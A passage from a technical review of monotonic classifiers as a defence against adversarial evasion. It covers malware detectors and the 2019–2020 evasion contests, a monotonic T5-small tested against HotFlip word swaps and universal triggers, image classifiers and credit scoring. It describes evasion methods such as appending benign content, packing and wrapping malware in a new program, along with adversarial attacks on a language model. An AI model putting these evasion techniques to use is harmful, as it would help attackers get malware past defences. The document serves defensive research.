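| 100% | 0% | 62% | 56% |

The ordinary detector is never clearly better than the combination, and the monotonic detector alone does best only when x is above about 70%. A defender who doesn't know x therefore has a good reason to use both, unless running two detectors is too expensive. None of these studies measured x among real attackers, but x probably rises once a detector is widely used, because malware authors then have more to gain from evading it.

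If analysts see altered malware soon after it appears, retraining can restore much of an ordinary detector's accuracy, as in the Android experiment, so a monotonicity constraint adds less. The constraint is more useful on devices that rarely receive updates, or where attackers can test their malware privately until it evades detection.

The constraint is a poor choice if attackers can remove or disguise malicious evidence as easily as they can add benign content. The monotonic detector's 62% would then fall as well, and the defender would have given up using benign evidence for a guarantee that most attackers could bypass.

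## Microsoft's deployment and the 2019 evasion contest

Most of the evidence on monotonic detectors comes from researchers who attacked models in their own laboratories. Two exceptions date from 2019. Microsoft described using monotonic models against real malware and was pleased with them. A public contest invited anyone to evade a monotonic neural network, and the winner got all 50 malicious files past it.

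### Monotonic models in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft deployed its first monotonic models in late 2018, after Incer and colleagues published the idea that year. They were logistic regression models, linear classifiers that convert their score to a probability. By mid-2019, Microsoft had three monotonic classifiers in the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus, each meant for a different kind of attack. When Defender encountered a new threat on a customer's computer, it sent a description of the file's features to this service, which classified the file in real time.

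Microsoft ran the monotonic models alongside ordinary ones. It says the monotonic models detected less malware overall, as it had expected, but caught some attacks that the ordinary models missed because of benign features. One monotonic model protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else blocked.

Microsoft reported these figures itself, without a controlled comparison. It doesn't say how many devices it protected in total or how often the monotonic models blocked legitimate files. Almost any additional model will catch some malware that the others miss, so part of the benefit may have come from having one more model. To isolate the effect of monotonicity, Microsoft could have added an ordinary model with the same features and counted the malware that only that model blocked.

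Microsoft's main example is LockerGoga, ransomware that appeared in early 2019 and encrypted the data of industrial companies. Some versions carried a valid digital signature, which an ordinary model may treat as evidence that a file is benign. Attackers often get such signatures by impersonating a registered business to certificate authorities. Microsoft's monotonic models ignored signatures, so a signature couldn't lower LockerGoga's score. Microsoft doesn't report how many LockerGoga files these models caught that the ordinary models missed.

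LockerGoga also shows that a signature is safe to use as benign evidence only if attackers can't obtain one. Incer and colleagues' detector used signatures only from signers with a long, clean record. That rule would exclude a newly invented company, but not an attacker who stole an established company's signing key.

According to Microsoft, an attacker who wants to evade a monotonic model "would have to remove malicious features". This restates premise 2 but omits the rest of the guarantee. An attacker doesn't need to change malware that the model never flagged, and doesn't have to remove anything if added content can lower a feature's value.

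The second gap matters for another attack that Microsoft discusses, in which researchers changed the verdicts of machine-learning detectors by appending text from a computer game to well-known malware. Microsoft says its monotonic models are key to preventing this, because added features can only raise the score. If each feature records whether a certain string is present, appending text can't lower the score. But it could if a feature measured the average length of a file's strings, because the game's text could raise or lower that average. Microsoft doesn't list the features its models used.

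### How a combination can lose the guarantee

Microsoft combined its classifiers by stacking, in which another model takes their scores and produces the final verdict. Padding may still lower the combined score, because it can lower the ordinary classifier's score, though not the monotonic one's.

Suppose the further model simply averages two scores and blocks a file at 0.6 or above:

| File | Ordinary model | Monotonic model | Average | Verdict |
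|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | blocked |
| Padded malware | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | missed |

If either model could block the file on its own at 0.6, as in Incer and colleagues' combined detector, the monotonic one would still block the padded malware. Microsoft doesn't say how its combining model weighed the scores. The 200,000 devices suggest that a monotonic model's score could sometimes outweigh conflicting scores from the other models, but not that it always could.

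Running in Microsoft's cloud also protected the models, independently of monotonicity. Malware authors usually test new versions privately against antivirus software until one evades detection. With the cloud models, they had to test their malware where Microsoft could watch, or release it untested.

### A monotonic network that reads raw bytes

The contest's monotonic network was a version of MalConv, which reads a Windows program as a sequence of bytes. Each byte's value, from 0 to 255, is a code, and a higher value doesn't mean more of anything, so it would make no sense to require that the score never fall as a byte's value rises.

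The network gets features with a meaningful order in later steps. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Security*, describe the version in the contest:

1. A lookup table turns each byte into eight numbers, which the network adjusts during training.
2. A layer of 128 filters examines the file in windows of 500 bytes. Each filter gives a high value to windows that contain a certain kind of pattern.
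3. Max-pooling keeps each filter's highest value across all the windows.
4. The last layers turn these 128 values into a verdict.

Fleshman and colleagues trained MalConv with no negative weights. As in MalSets, an extra window can raise a filter's highest value but can't lower it. The score should therefore never fall when the attacker adds windows, whatever bytes they contain.

Fleshman and colleagues trained the ordinary and non-negative networks on 2 million files and tested them on another 80,000. They also trained two linear classifiers that used the presence or absence of six-byte sequences in a file as features. The attacker knew everything about each model and added an unused section to the end of the malware.

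| Model | Detection rate, no attack | AUC, no attack | Malware that evaded after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 97.2% | 98.1% | 95.4% |
| Non-negative MalConv | 88.8% | 95.3% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences, ordinary | 98.7% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Byte sequences, non-negative | 88.5% | 95.5% | 0% |

The ordinary MalConv was probably even weaker than the table suggests. For the remaining 4.6% of files, its score was so close to 1 that the computer rounded it to 1, so the attack had no gradient to follow. Fleshman and colleagues note that a persistent attacker could get around this. Adding just 41 sequences was enough to make the ordinary byte-sequence model miss every file.

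The constraint lowered accuracy mostly by making the model miss more malware. The published accuracy and precision imply that both versions of MalConv flagged roughly 9% of benign files, so their detection rates can be compared fairly, and the constrained version's was 8.4 percentage points lower. But 9% is far too many false alarms for antivirus software, and these figures don't show how much detection would fall at a false positive rate of 1% or less.

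Adding words could not defeat the monotonic spam filters from the same study, but detection fell from 99.3% to 82.0% on the 2006 collection and from 99.9% to 94.0% on the 2007 one. The 2006 figures imply that the filter flagged about 15% of legitimate mail, which few users would accept. It still outperformed an earlier defence by Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, which caught 74.3% of the 2006 spam under a weaker attack, with lower precision.

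Fleshman and colleagues suggest using the ordinary model normally and switching to the monotonic one during an attack. The monotonic model's confidence was much lower on attacked files, so low confidence could trigger the switch. This would avoid most of the loss in accuracy from using the monotonic model, but a defender who failed to notice an attack would be unprotected.

### Why 0.6% of the malware still evaded

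In theory, no malware should have evaded the non-negative MalConv by adding content. Fleshman and colleagues traced the exceptions to how the network handles files of different lengths. It always reads 2.1 million positions and fills those after the end of a shorter file with a special padding value.

The malware in the training data was shorter on average than the benign software, so the network learned to treat padding as slightly malicious. When an attacker adds a section to a file, the section replaces some of this padding in the network's input. This removes a little evidence of malice, so premise 3 fails.

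Only small files evaded detection, and only when the new section made up half of the final file. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. This supports the explanation, because random bytes shouldn't look especially benign.

The amount of padding shouldn't matter as long as some windows contain only padding, because max-pooling keeps only the highest value. A program of 100,000 bytes leaves 2 million positions of padding, and doubling its length still leaves 1.9 million. The more important change may be in the window where the program ends and the padding begins, because the new section replaces the padding there. Fleshman and colleagues didn't test this.

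Their proposed repair, which would work in either case, is to hold the padding's eight numbers at zero during training. Replacing padding with real content then cannot lower a window's values, as long as no other byte has negative numbers in the lookup table.

Fleshman and colleagues also expected the defence to work if the attacker inserted content between a program's functions instead of at the end. This is less certain, because an insertion shifts everything after it, so a suspicious pattern that fit inside one 500-byte window may be split between two. The filter's highest value may then fall even though all the malicious bytes are still there.

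### Fifty files and three detectors

In August 2019, the security company Endgame, the antivirus tester MRG Effitas and the malware-analysis company VMRay held a contest in which contestants tried to evade three malware detectors. Endgame, which later joined Elastic, published the rules in *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*. Contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and complete copies of the detectors, which were MalConv, non-negative MalConv and a boosted-tree model that used EMBER's features. Each file earned one point per detector it evaded, for a maximum total of 150, provided that it still behaved as before in a sandbox.

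The organisers set each detector's threshold low enough to flag all 50 files at the start. This made premise 1 true for those files but caused many false alarms. Elastic reports a false positive rate below 5 in 1,000 for the boosted trees and above 1 in 2 for both versions of MalConv, and says that none of the three was ready for real use.

Ceschin and colleagues measured the problem by scanning a fresh installation of Windows, which contained 448 programs and 2,422 code libraries. They also tested the detectors on randomly selected malware from a public repository. The last column shows the results for malware that had not been packed.

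| Detector | Clean Windows programs flagged | Clean Windows libraries flagged | Malware flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 71.2% | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| Non-negative MalConv | 87.7% | 80.6% | 54.8% |
| Boosted trees | 0% | 0% | 67.2% |

The non-negative network flagged a larger share of the clean Windows files than of the malware. Windows system files aren't typical of all benign software, but a detector with these results is useless in practice. Nearly half of the malware in the repository sample would have passed without any attack, so premise 1 had already failed for those files.

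About 70 people registered, and 11 got past at least one detector, according to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*. William Fleshman, lead author of the paper that had proposed the non-negative network, was the first to reach the maximum score of 150. Another contestant reached it a few hours later. Ceschin and Botacin's research group, SECRET (2020), says it came second. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* gives a provisional score of 133 for Jakub Debski, the company's chief product officer.

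The scores changed several times because the contest's software wrongly accepted some broken files and rejected some working ones. The organisers later confirmed that Fleshman's solution was valid. A score of 150 means all 50 files evaded the non-negative network.

### Which premises the contestants broke

MRG Effitas lists three methods that contestants used: adding data to the end of a file, adding new sections (preferably from benign programs), and packing. Ceschin and colleagues used a fourth. They placed the whole malicious program inside a new one that released it when run, then added data from benign software.

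| Change | Effect on the features | Premise broken for the non-negative network |
|---|---|---|
| Data added at the end | Padding disappears; benign content appears | 3 or 4 |
| Sections from benign programs | The same, and existing content may move | 3 or 4 |
| Packing | The original evidence becomes unreadable | 2 |
| Malware placed inside a new program | The original bytes move, and benign content surrounds them | 2, if the threat model covers only additions at the end; otherwise 3 or 4 |

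Packing is the least surprising success, because Fleshman and colleagues had explicitly excluded it from their threat model, but it was not reliable. When Ceschin and colleagues packed ordinary malware with a popular tool, the detection rate rose from 67.2% to 88.1% for the boosted trees and from 54.8% to 56.4% for the non-negative network. The trees had apparently learned to associate the tool itself with malware. A less common packer, combined with added data, evaded all three detectors but broke some of the malware.

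Putting the malware inside a new program affected the detectors differently. The boosted trees read the new program's ordinary-looking header and sections, so they lost most of their evidence about the original. A network that reads raw bytes still received all of the malware, only at a different position. If the network had truly been monotonic in a file's content, this change alone should not have helped the malware evade detection unless it moved malicious code across window boundaries or past the network's length limit.

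Adding content without removing any is the best test of monotonicity because it stays within the original threat model. Ceschin and colleagues tested such additions separately. Some malware evaded the non-negative network after the researchers added only random data, and all three detectors missed many more files after they added 10,000 or more strings from benign software. The detectors had flagged these files beforehand and the researchers removed nothing, so premises 1 and 2 held, and either premise 3 or premise 4 must have failed.

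The padding problem is one possible cause. It would explain why random data worked, and why adding more than a million bytes, which leaves little or no padding, had a stronger effect. The low threshold would have made the problem worse. To flag all 50 files, the organisers had to set it no higher than the lowest score among them, so even a slight loss of evidence could change the verdict for at least one file.

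### An output layer that can undo the constraint

Premise 4 may also have failed, because of how the contest's network produced its verdict. Fleshman and colleagues' design for malware has a single output, which measures malicious evidence. Ceschin and colleagues describe the contest's version as having one output for each class, with a softmax function to convert the two outputs into probabilities. If m is the malicious output and b the benign one, softmax gives

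P(malicious) = eᵐ / (eᵐ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m − b))

The verdict depends on the difference m − b. Suppose some harmless text has a weight of 1 in m and 3 in b. Neither weight is negative, but adding the text lowers m − b by 2, as a single weight of −2 would. The network can therefore pass every check for negative weights and still treat content as benign.

Fleshman and colleagues had warned about this in 2018, when they adapted the constraint to image classifiers with many classes. They cited a proof by Chorowski and Zurada that any non-negative network with a softmax output has an equivalent network without the constraint, so they replaced softmax with separate outputs.

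One of Ceschin and colleagues' examples suggests that the contest's network did use benign evidence. The network rated a piece of spyware as malicious with 75.1% confidence. After the researchers put the spyware inside a new program and added data from a core Windows file, the network rated the result as benign with 98.7% confidence. It had rated the Windows file itself as benign with only 73.3% confidence. A monotonic network can't rate a file that contains all the evidence in the Windows file as more benign than the Windows file itself. However, the researchers may have added only parts of the Windows file, in which case the comparison doesn't show that the network used benign evidence.

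If the description of the output layer is accurate, the contest didn't test a monotonic model, despite the organisers' statement that the network could look only for malicious evidence. If the description is wrong, the padding problem could still account for the evasions by plain additions. Either way, the theorem still holds, but the contest shows how easily a model can fail to be monotonic even when its designers believe it is. A simple check would have revealed the problem by adding random data and benign strings to flagged files and testing whether any score fell.

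Ceschin and colleagues recommend that detectors rely on whether malicious features are present rather than how often they occur, which is consistent with premise 3.

### The winning defence in 2020

The organisers repeated the contest in 2020 and let contestants submit detectors as well as attacks. SECRET reports that each detector had to have a false positive rate below 1%, miss less than 10% of malware and return a verdict within five seconds. These rules excluded detectors like the 2019 version of MalConv.

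According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), only two teams submitted valid detectors, and the organisers added a third, based on EMBER. The attackers had full access to the EMBER model but could only submit files to the other two and see the results. About 60 people registered, and five got past at least one detector with working malware.

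Quiring, Pirch and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig developed the winning defence, PEberus, which they describe in *Against All Odds* (2020). PEberus combined several models, including a monotonic one, and flagged a file if any of them did. This rule preserves the monotonic model's guarantee, as in Incer and colleagues' combined detector.

The monotonic model used absolute counts instead of shares like EMBER's, so its features satisfied premise 3 for added content.

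PEberus won because it held up best against the contest's attackers. Its monotonic model should resist attacks that only add benign content. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that hide the malware's contents, because those attacks break premise 2.

The monotonic model may not fully explain PEberus's result. Quiring and colleagues also dealt with differences between what a detector reads in a file and what Windows runs, and attackers often put added content in those places. Another part of PEberus was stateful, meaning it took earlier submissions into account. Either defense could have stopped attacks that the monotonic model would have missed, and the contest ranked only whole systems.

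Ceschin and Botacin won the attackers' side with the maximum score, mainly by disguising the malware's contents and adding unused imports. They defeated three detectors, including their own, which came second among the defences. CUJO AI first declared another contestant the winner, but then found that during the contest's last five days its system had accepted files that crashed.

By the end of both contests, every file had evaded every detector. The winning files in 2020 combined concealment with additions, so they don't show whether additions alone could have evaded PEberus. The 2020 results therefore don't show whether additions succeeded in 2019 because of the non-negative MalConv's padding, its output layer or something else. Concealment succeeded in both years, and no choice of weights or output layer would have prevented it.

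## Monotonic constraints in language models, image classifiers and credit scoring

The guarantee against added content works for malware because padding moves well-chosen features in only one direction, whereas changes to prompts, photographs and loan applications can move features in either direction. A monotonicity constraint can still help in these cases, but how much it protects depends on which ordering the model uses and whether an attacker's changes follow it.

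### A language model with monotonic feed-forward layers

In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) applied a monotonicity constraint to T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters, which they trained to summarise text. T5-small represents each word or word fragment as a list of 512 numbers, called the hidden state. Attention layers combine information from different words, and feed-forward layers then process each word's hidden state separately.

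The researchers replaced all the feed-forward layers, which contain about 40% of the parameters. They did not constrain the attention layers, the residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) or the normalisation steps (which rescale the hidden state).

A single number in a hidden state has no obvious meaning, so the researchers first had to define an order. They use a matrix A whose rows are directions in the hidden state. Each direction is meant to measure a quality, such as how serious a described risk is. One way to find such a direction is to train a simple classifier on pairs of prompts in which one makes a stronger claim than the other. For a hidden state h, the list Ah gives its position along each direction. The new layer computes

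F(h) = h + A†g(Ah)

where g is a small network with non-negative weights and A† is a matrix chosen so that AA† is the identity. Multiplying both sides by A gives

AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah)

If no entry of Ah decreases, neither term on the right can decrease, so the layer is monotonic along the chosen directions. Cooper and colleagues don't state how many directions they used in the experiments or how they chose them, so it is unclear which qualities the trained model puts in order.

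### Why the theorem doesn't cover the whole model

An attention layer takes weighted averages with weights that add up to 1, so an added word takes weight away from the others, just as padding lowers the shares in a byte histogram. Suppose a word has a position of 4 on the "serious risk" direction and gets all the attention. An attacker then adds a harmless word with a position of 0 that gets half the attention, and the average falls to 2. If g returns its input, the next feed-forward layer turns 4 into 8 but 2 into 4, so the added word halves the measured risk even though the layer is monotonic.

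Swapping words can lower a position even without attention, because the new word may start out lower than the one it replaces. Premise 3 therefore fails for both kinds of change. Premise 4 holds only inside the feed-forward layers, and Cooper and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is monotonic.

They left attention unconstrained because added words sometimes need to weaken or reverse earlier ones. Adding "not" to "the drug is safe", for example, should reverse the meaning, and a model that couldn't do this would misread negations and corrections. Because attention is unconstrained, any gain in robustness is an experimental finding and has not been proven.

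### Results on summaries and attacks

The researchers trained the model on about 150,000 examples from DialogSum, HighlightSum and a collection of scientific abstracts. They then tested it on 200 news articles from each of two other datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. They scored its summaries with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person.

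They compared the monotonic model with a baseline, which had the same further training but no constraint, and with the original T5-small. They used two attacks:

- **HotFlip** uses the model's gradients, which estimate how small changes to the input would affect its error, to choose five words and their replacements. The researchers ran it on 100 articles and counted a success when the model's error in predicting the human-written summary rose by more than 10%.
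- **Universal triggers** are short strings of words that the attacker puts in front of every input. The researchers optimised them on 80 examples and tested them on 120 others.

| Measure | Original T5-small | Baseline | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, CNN/DailyMail | 26.6 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| ROUGE-L, XSUM | 13.3 | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| HotFlip success rate | 69% | 63% | 19% |
| Average rise in error, HotFlip | 21.3% | 16.2% | 5.2% |
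| Average rise in error, triggers | 0.97% | 0.89% | 0.73% |

The constraint lowered ROUGE-L by 0.8 points on CNN/DailyMail, or about 3%, which is within the uncertainty of a 200-article test. The further training had already lowered it by 1.6 points.

The paper's abstract reports a drop in attack success from about 69% to 19%, but the 69% is for the original model. The baseline's 63% is the fairer comparison, and the drop is still large. The monotonic model's higher initial error could account for part of the drop, because it makes the same absolute rise in error a smaller percentage. But this explains little, since the absolute rise also fell, from 0.35 to 0.14.

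Only the triggers resemble padding, because they add text and remove none. They barely affected any of the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the constraint protects against additions. The improvement was against word swaps, which the theorem for additive attacks doesn't cover.

Cooper and colleagues also claim better robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, but they report no jailbreak test. A small summarising model would be poorly suited to such a test because it has no trained refusals to bypass.

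### Was it the monotonicity that helped?

HotFlip had full access to the monotonic model, but the researchers didn't adapt the attack to the defence. To explain the result, they argue that some units in the constrained layers reach a flat part of their activation, which shrinks the gradients that HotFlip needs. If so, damaging word swaps may still exist that the unadapted attack fails to find, as happened with defensive distillation in Kouzemtchenko's malware experiments.

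Cooper and colleagues don't report two tests that would help settle the question. One is to give the monotonic model the swaps that worked on the baseline. The other is to try many replacement words and measure the error directly, without gradients. The explanation also depends on the model using an activation function that levels off for large inputs. ReLU does not level off, and the paper doesn't name the function used.

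The comparison with the baseline doesn't isolate monotonicity either. The baseline kept T5's original feed-forward layers, while the monotonic model got new layers that could respond only to the directions in A and initially had almost no effect. The monotonic model also had a longer warm-up. Any of these differences could make a model less sensitive to individual words, especially if A has few directions. A better control would use the same new layers and warm-up but let g have negative weights.

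The reported results also come from one training run of each model. The researchers repeated HotFlip with two more random seeds and got identical results, but they attacked the same trained models each time, so the repeats don't show whether a second training run would give a similar result.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a test on a larger model. The study justifies running those experiments, but it is weak evidence that monotonicity would protect the much larger language models now in use.

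### Image classifiers

If a classifier's features are the brightness values of pixels, monotonicity means that brightening a pixel can't lower the score. An attacker can still darken pixels, so the constraint blocks only half of the possible changes. Fleshman and colleagues illustrated this in 2018 with networks that distinguished handwritten ones from zeros. To make a one look like a zero, the attack on an ordinary network added a faint ring. This didn't work against a network with non-negative weights, so the attack erased part of the one instead.

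They also tested classifiers with 10 to 200 classes, where no single class corresponds to "malicious". Such classifiers normally use softmax, so an attacker who wants a cat photograph labelled "potato" only has to add evidence for "potato", as with the two-output malware network described earlier. Ignoring the other classes, "potato" reaches 99% confidence once its raw score is 4.6 higher than that of "cat".

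Fleshman and colleagues recast the problem as a separate yes-or-no question for each class. Each output lies between 0 and 1, and the network divides it by the sum of all the outputs to get a probability. If the cat output stays at 0.9, then even a potato output of 1 gives only

1 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%

To reach 99%, the attacker has to lower the cat output to about 0.01, which means removing from the picture whatever the network detects as a cat. The non-negative weights were meant to make this harder. The researchers applied them only to the last layers of networks they had already trained in the usual way, so the networks as a whole were not monotonic in pixel brightness.

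The change reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points on four datasets. The attacks aimed to produce a chosen wrong label with at least a set level of confidence. They never succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have 10 classes each, when the required confidence was above about 30%. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes, that threshold was 2% or less.

The constrained networks were easier to fool when the attacker accepted low confidence, so a defender could reject uncertain answers. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the constrained network's average confidence was 93.8%, and rejecting every answer with confidence of 40% or below would have lowered accuracy by only 1.2%.

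Fleshman and colleagues also ran the transfer test that the language-model study lacks. Images altered to fool an unconstrained network fooled the constrained one only about 1% of the time, so hidden gradients probably don't fully explain its resistance. They acknowledged that stronger attacks already available in 2018 defeated the method. It also gave no benefit against attackers who would accept any wrong label.

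### Bounds for changes in both directions

Monotonic networks can still help a developer check the effect of small changes in both directions. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network as the difference between two monotonic ones, f = g − h. If every input lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, then

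g(l) − h(u) ≤ f(x) ≤ g(u) − h(l)

so evaluating g and h at the two limits bounds the output. For a photograph, l would be the image with every pixel darkened as far as the threat model allows, and u the image with every pixel brightened.

The bounds are always valid but can be loose. For example, the function 1 − |x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. Writing it as min(x, 1) minus max(x − 1, 0) gives bounds of −1 and 1, while writing it as x minus 2 · max(x − 1, 0) gives looser bounds of −2 and 2. The researchers therefore train the network to keep the bounds close together, and they came within 0.5% of the smallest gap possible for a difference of two monotonic functions. They tested the method on regression problems and simulated physical systems, not on images.

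The combined network f is not monotonic, since subtracting h lets its output fall as an input rises. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) proves a related result for encoders, which turn an image or other input into a shorter list of features. A monotonic encoder can group inputs in the same way as an ordinary one if it has up to twice as many outputs. The factor of two is consistent with subtraction, because two monotonic outputs can replace each output that isn't monotonic. A classifier that subtracts one from the other then recovers the non-monotonic behavior the constraint was supposed to exclude, including its weaknesses.

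### What monotonicity is for in credit scoring

A lender's risk score estimates how likely an applicant is to default. In credit scoring, the monotonic constraints come from economics. More debt relative to income should never lower the risk score, and more income should never raise it. These constraints are meant to keep scores consistent, so that if two applicants differ only in their debts, the one who owes more doesn't get a lower risk score, and paying off a loan doesn't make an applicant look riskier.

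*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) calls the monotonicity constraint "normative rather than statistical", meaning that a model that violates it is unacceptable however accurate it is. US supervisors require risk models to be conceptually sound and explainable, and monotonicity is a common way to meet these requirements. The same paper also describes monotonicity in every input as a requirement of regulated scoring, but a companion paper, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026), more carefully says that this strict form is "not a regulatory mandate".

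As with malware, the feature map matters as much as the model. Lenders often summarise a borrower's history with features such as average balance, highest balance and number of months over the limit, and feed these to monotonic boosted trees. A higher balance in any month can't lower any of these features, but it can lower the trend in balances. If a borrower owed 100 last month and 200 this month, the increase is 100. If they had owed 180 last month, the increase would be only 20. Tan therefore excludes trends from the score.

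A monotonic model can also let a score fall over time, unlike Chistyakov and colleagues' malware detector, in which later events can never lower the score. One of Tan's features is a running total of debt in which older balances count for less. With a decay of one half, a balance of 80 counts as 40 a month later and 20 the month after that. Owing more in any month never lowers the total, but the total falls once the borrower stops owing money.

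Monotonicity covers only part of what people mean by fairness. It doesn't prevent a model from using an applicant's race or sex, or features that stand in for them. Counterfactual fairness means that a decision would not change if the applicant belonged to another group. Wurm treats it as a separate property that is just as hard to check in a finished network.

Monotonic constraints reduce AUC much less in credit scoring than in malware detection. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared boosted trees with and without the constraints on five public datasets, using three software libraries. The largest relative loss in AUC was 2.9%. On a set of more than a million peer-to-peer loans, with 3 of 8 features constrained, the average loss was 0.1%. Gimenez and colleagues' boosted trees for malware lost about 5% and 17% by the same measure, depending on the features. The difference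 is probably because the credit constraints mostly match how borrowers behave, and Koklev left a feature unconstrained if its direction was unclear, while a monotonic malware detector has to ignore informative evidence that a file is benign.

AUC can understate how much constraints hurt a model's performance, because it measures only how well the model ranks applicants. On data about Polish companies, with 41 of 64 features constrained, AUC fell by an average of 2.4%, but the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, got 12.9% worse. That would affect a lender that uses those probabilities to set interest rates.

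### Applicants who game the score

Padding malware raises its feature values, whereas a credit applicant who wants a lower risk score understates a risk factor. Under the monotonic constraint, this lie never raises the score and often lowers it.

Suppose a lender calculates

risk score = 40 × (debt-to-income ratio) + 10 × (missed payments in the past year)

and declines anyone who scores 30 or more. An applicant has a ratio of 0.6 and one missed payment.

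| What the applicant reports | Ratio | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.6 | 1 | 34 | declined |
| More debt than they have | 0.8 | 1 | 42 | declined |
| Less debt than they have | 0.4 | 1 | 26 | approved |
| No missed payment | 0.6 | 0 | 24 | approved |

The rule is monotonic, but the applicant can still get the loan by lying about either factor, so the lender needs a reliable source for the figures, such as a credit bureau.

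*Strategic Classification* (2015) models this kind of problem as a game. The lender publishes a rule, applicants change their features when doing so leaves them better off, and the lender tries to classify them by their original features. In the example, suppose an applicant can benefit from understating the ratio by up to 0.2, which lowers the score by 8. The lender can respond by lowering the threshold from 30 to 22. If everyone understates their ratio by the full 0.2, the lender approves the same people as it would if everyone had been honest.

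Honest applicants are then worse off. Someone with a true ratio of 0.4 and one missed payment scores 26, which was enough for approval before but now leads to rejection unless they lie too. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) examines the general problem that rules that guard against gaming can make approval harder for people who deserve it.

Monotonicity protects the lender when applicants can only leave information out. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* proposes a form of logistic regression for this case in which all feature values and weights are positive, so disclosing a feature can only raise an applicant's score. For example, if a good repayment record adds 2 points, a poor one adds 1 and a missing one adds 0, hiding a poor record lowers the score by a point. But an applicant who has never borrowed then scores below an otherwise identical applicant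 who repaid badly. The method also doesn't stop applicants from falsely claiming a good record.

Some applicants game credit scores without lying. They may hold several credit cards because they believe it improves their score, but *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that this has nothing to do with whether they will repay. Checking the figures doesn't help, because they are true. Keeping the rule secret doesn't prevent the behaviour either, because people try to work out the rule and can find plenty of advice online. If a monotonic rule rewards open credit lines, it rewards everyone who opens more of them. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) adds that such changes can be harder for members of minority groups, so a rule that is consistent for each applicant may still favour those who can game it more easily.

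A lender can instead give less weight to features that are easy to change, but it has to know how easy each one is. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya in which 1,557 people received a smartphone app modelled on digital lending apps. The app determined cash payments based on how each person used their phone. The researchers estimated how hard it was for people to manipulate their behaviour and built decision rules that accounted for this. Chen and colleagues used the prices of Twitter accounts only to choose the direction of each constraint, but a lender also needs estimates of how hard features are to manipulate to decide how much weight each should get.
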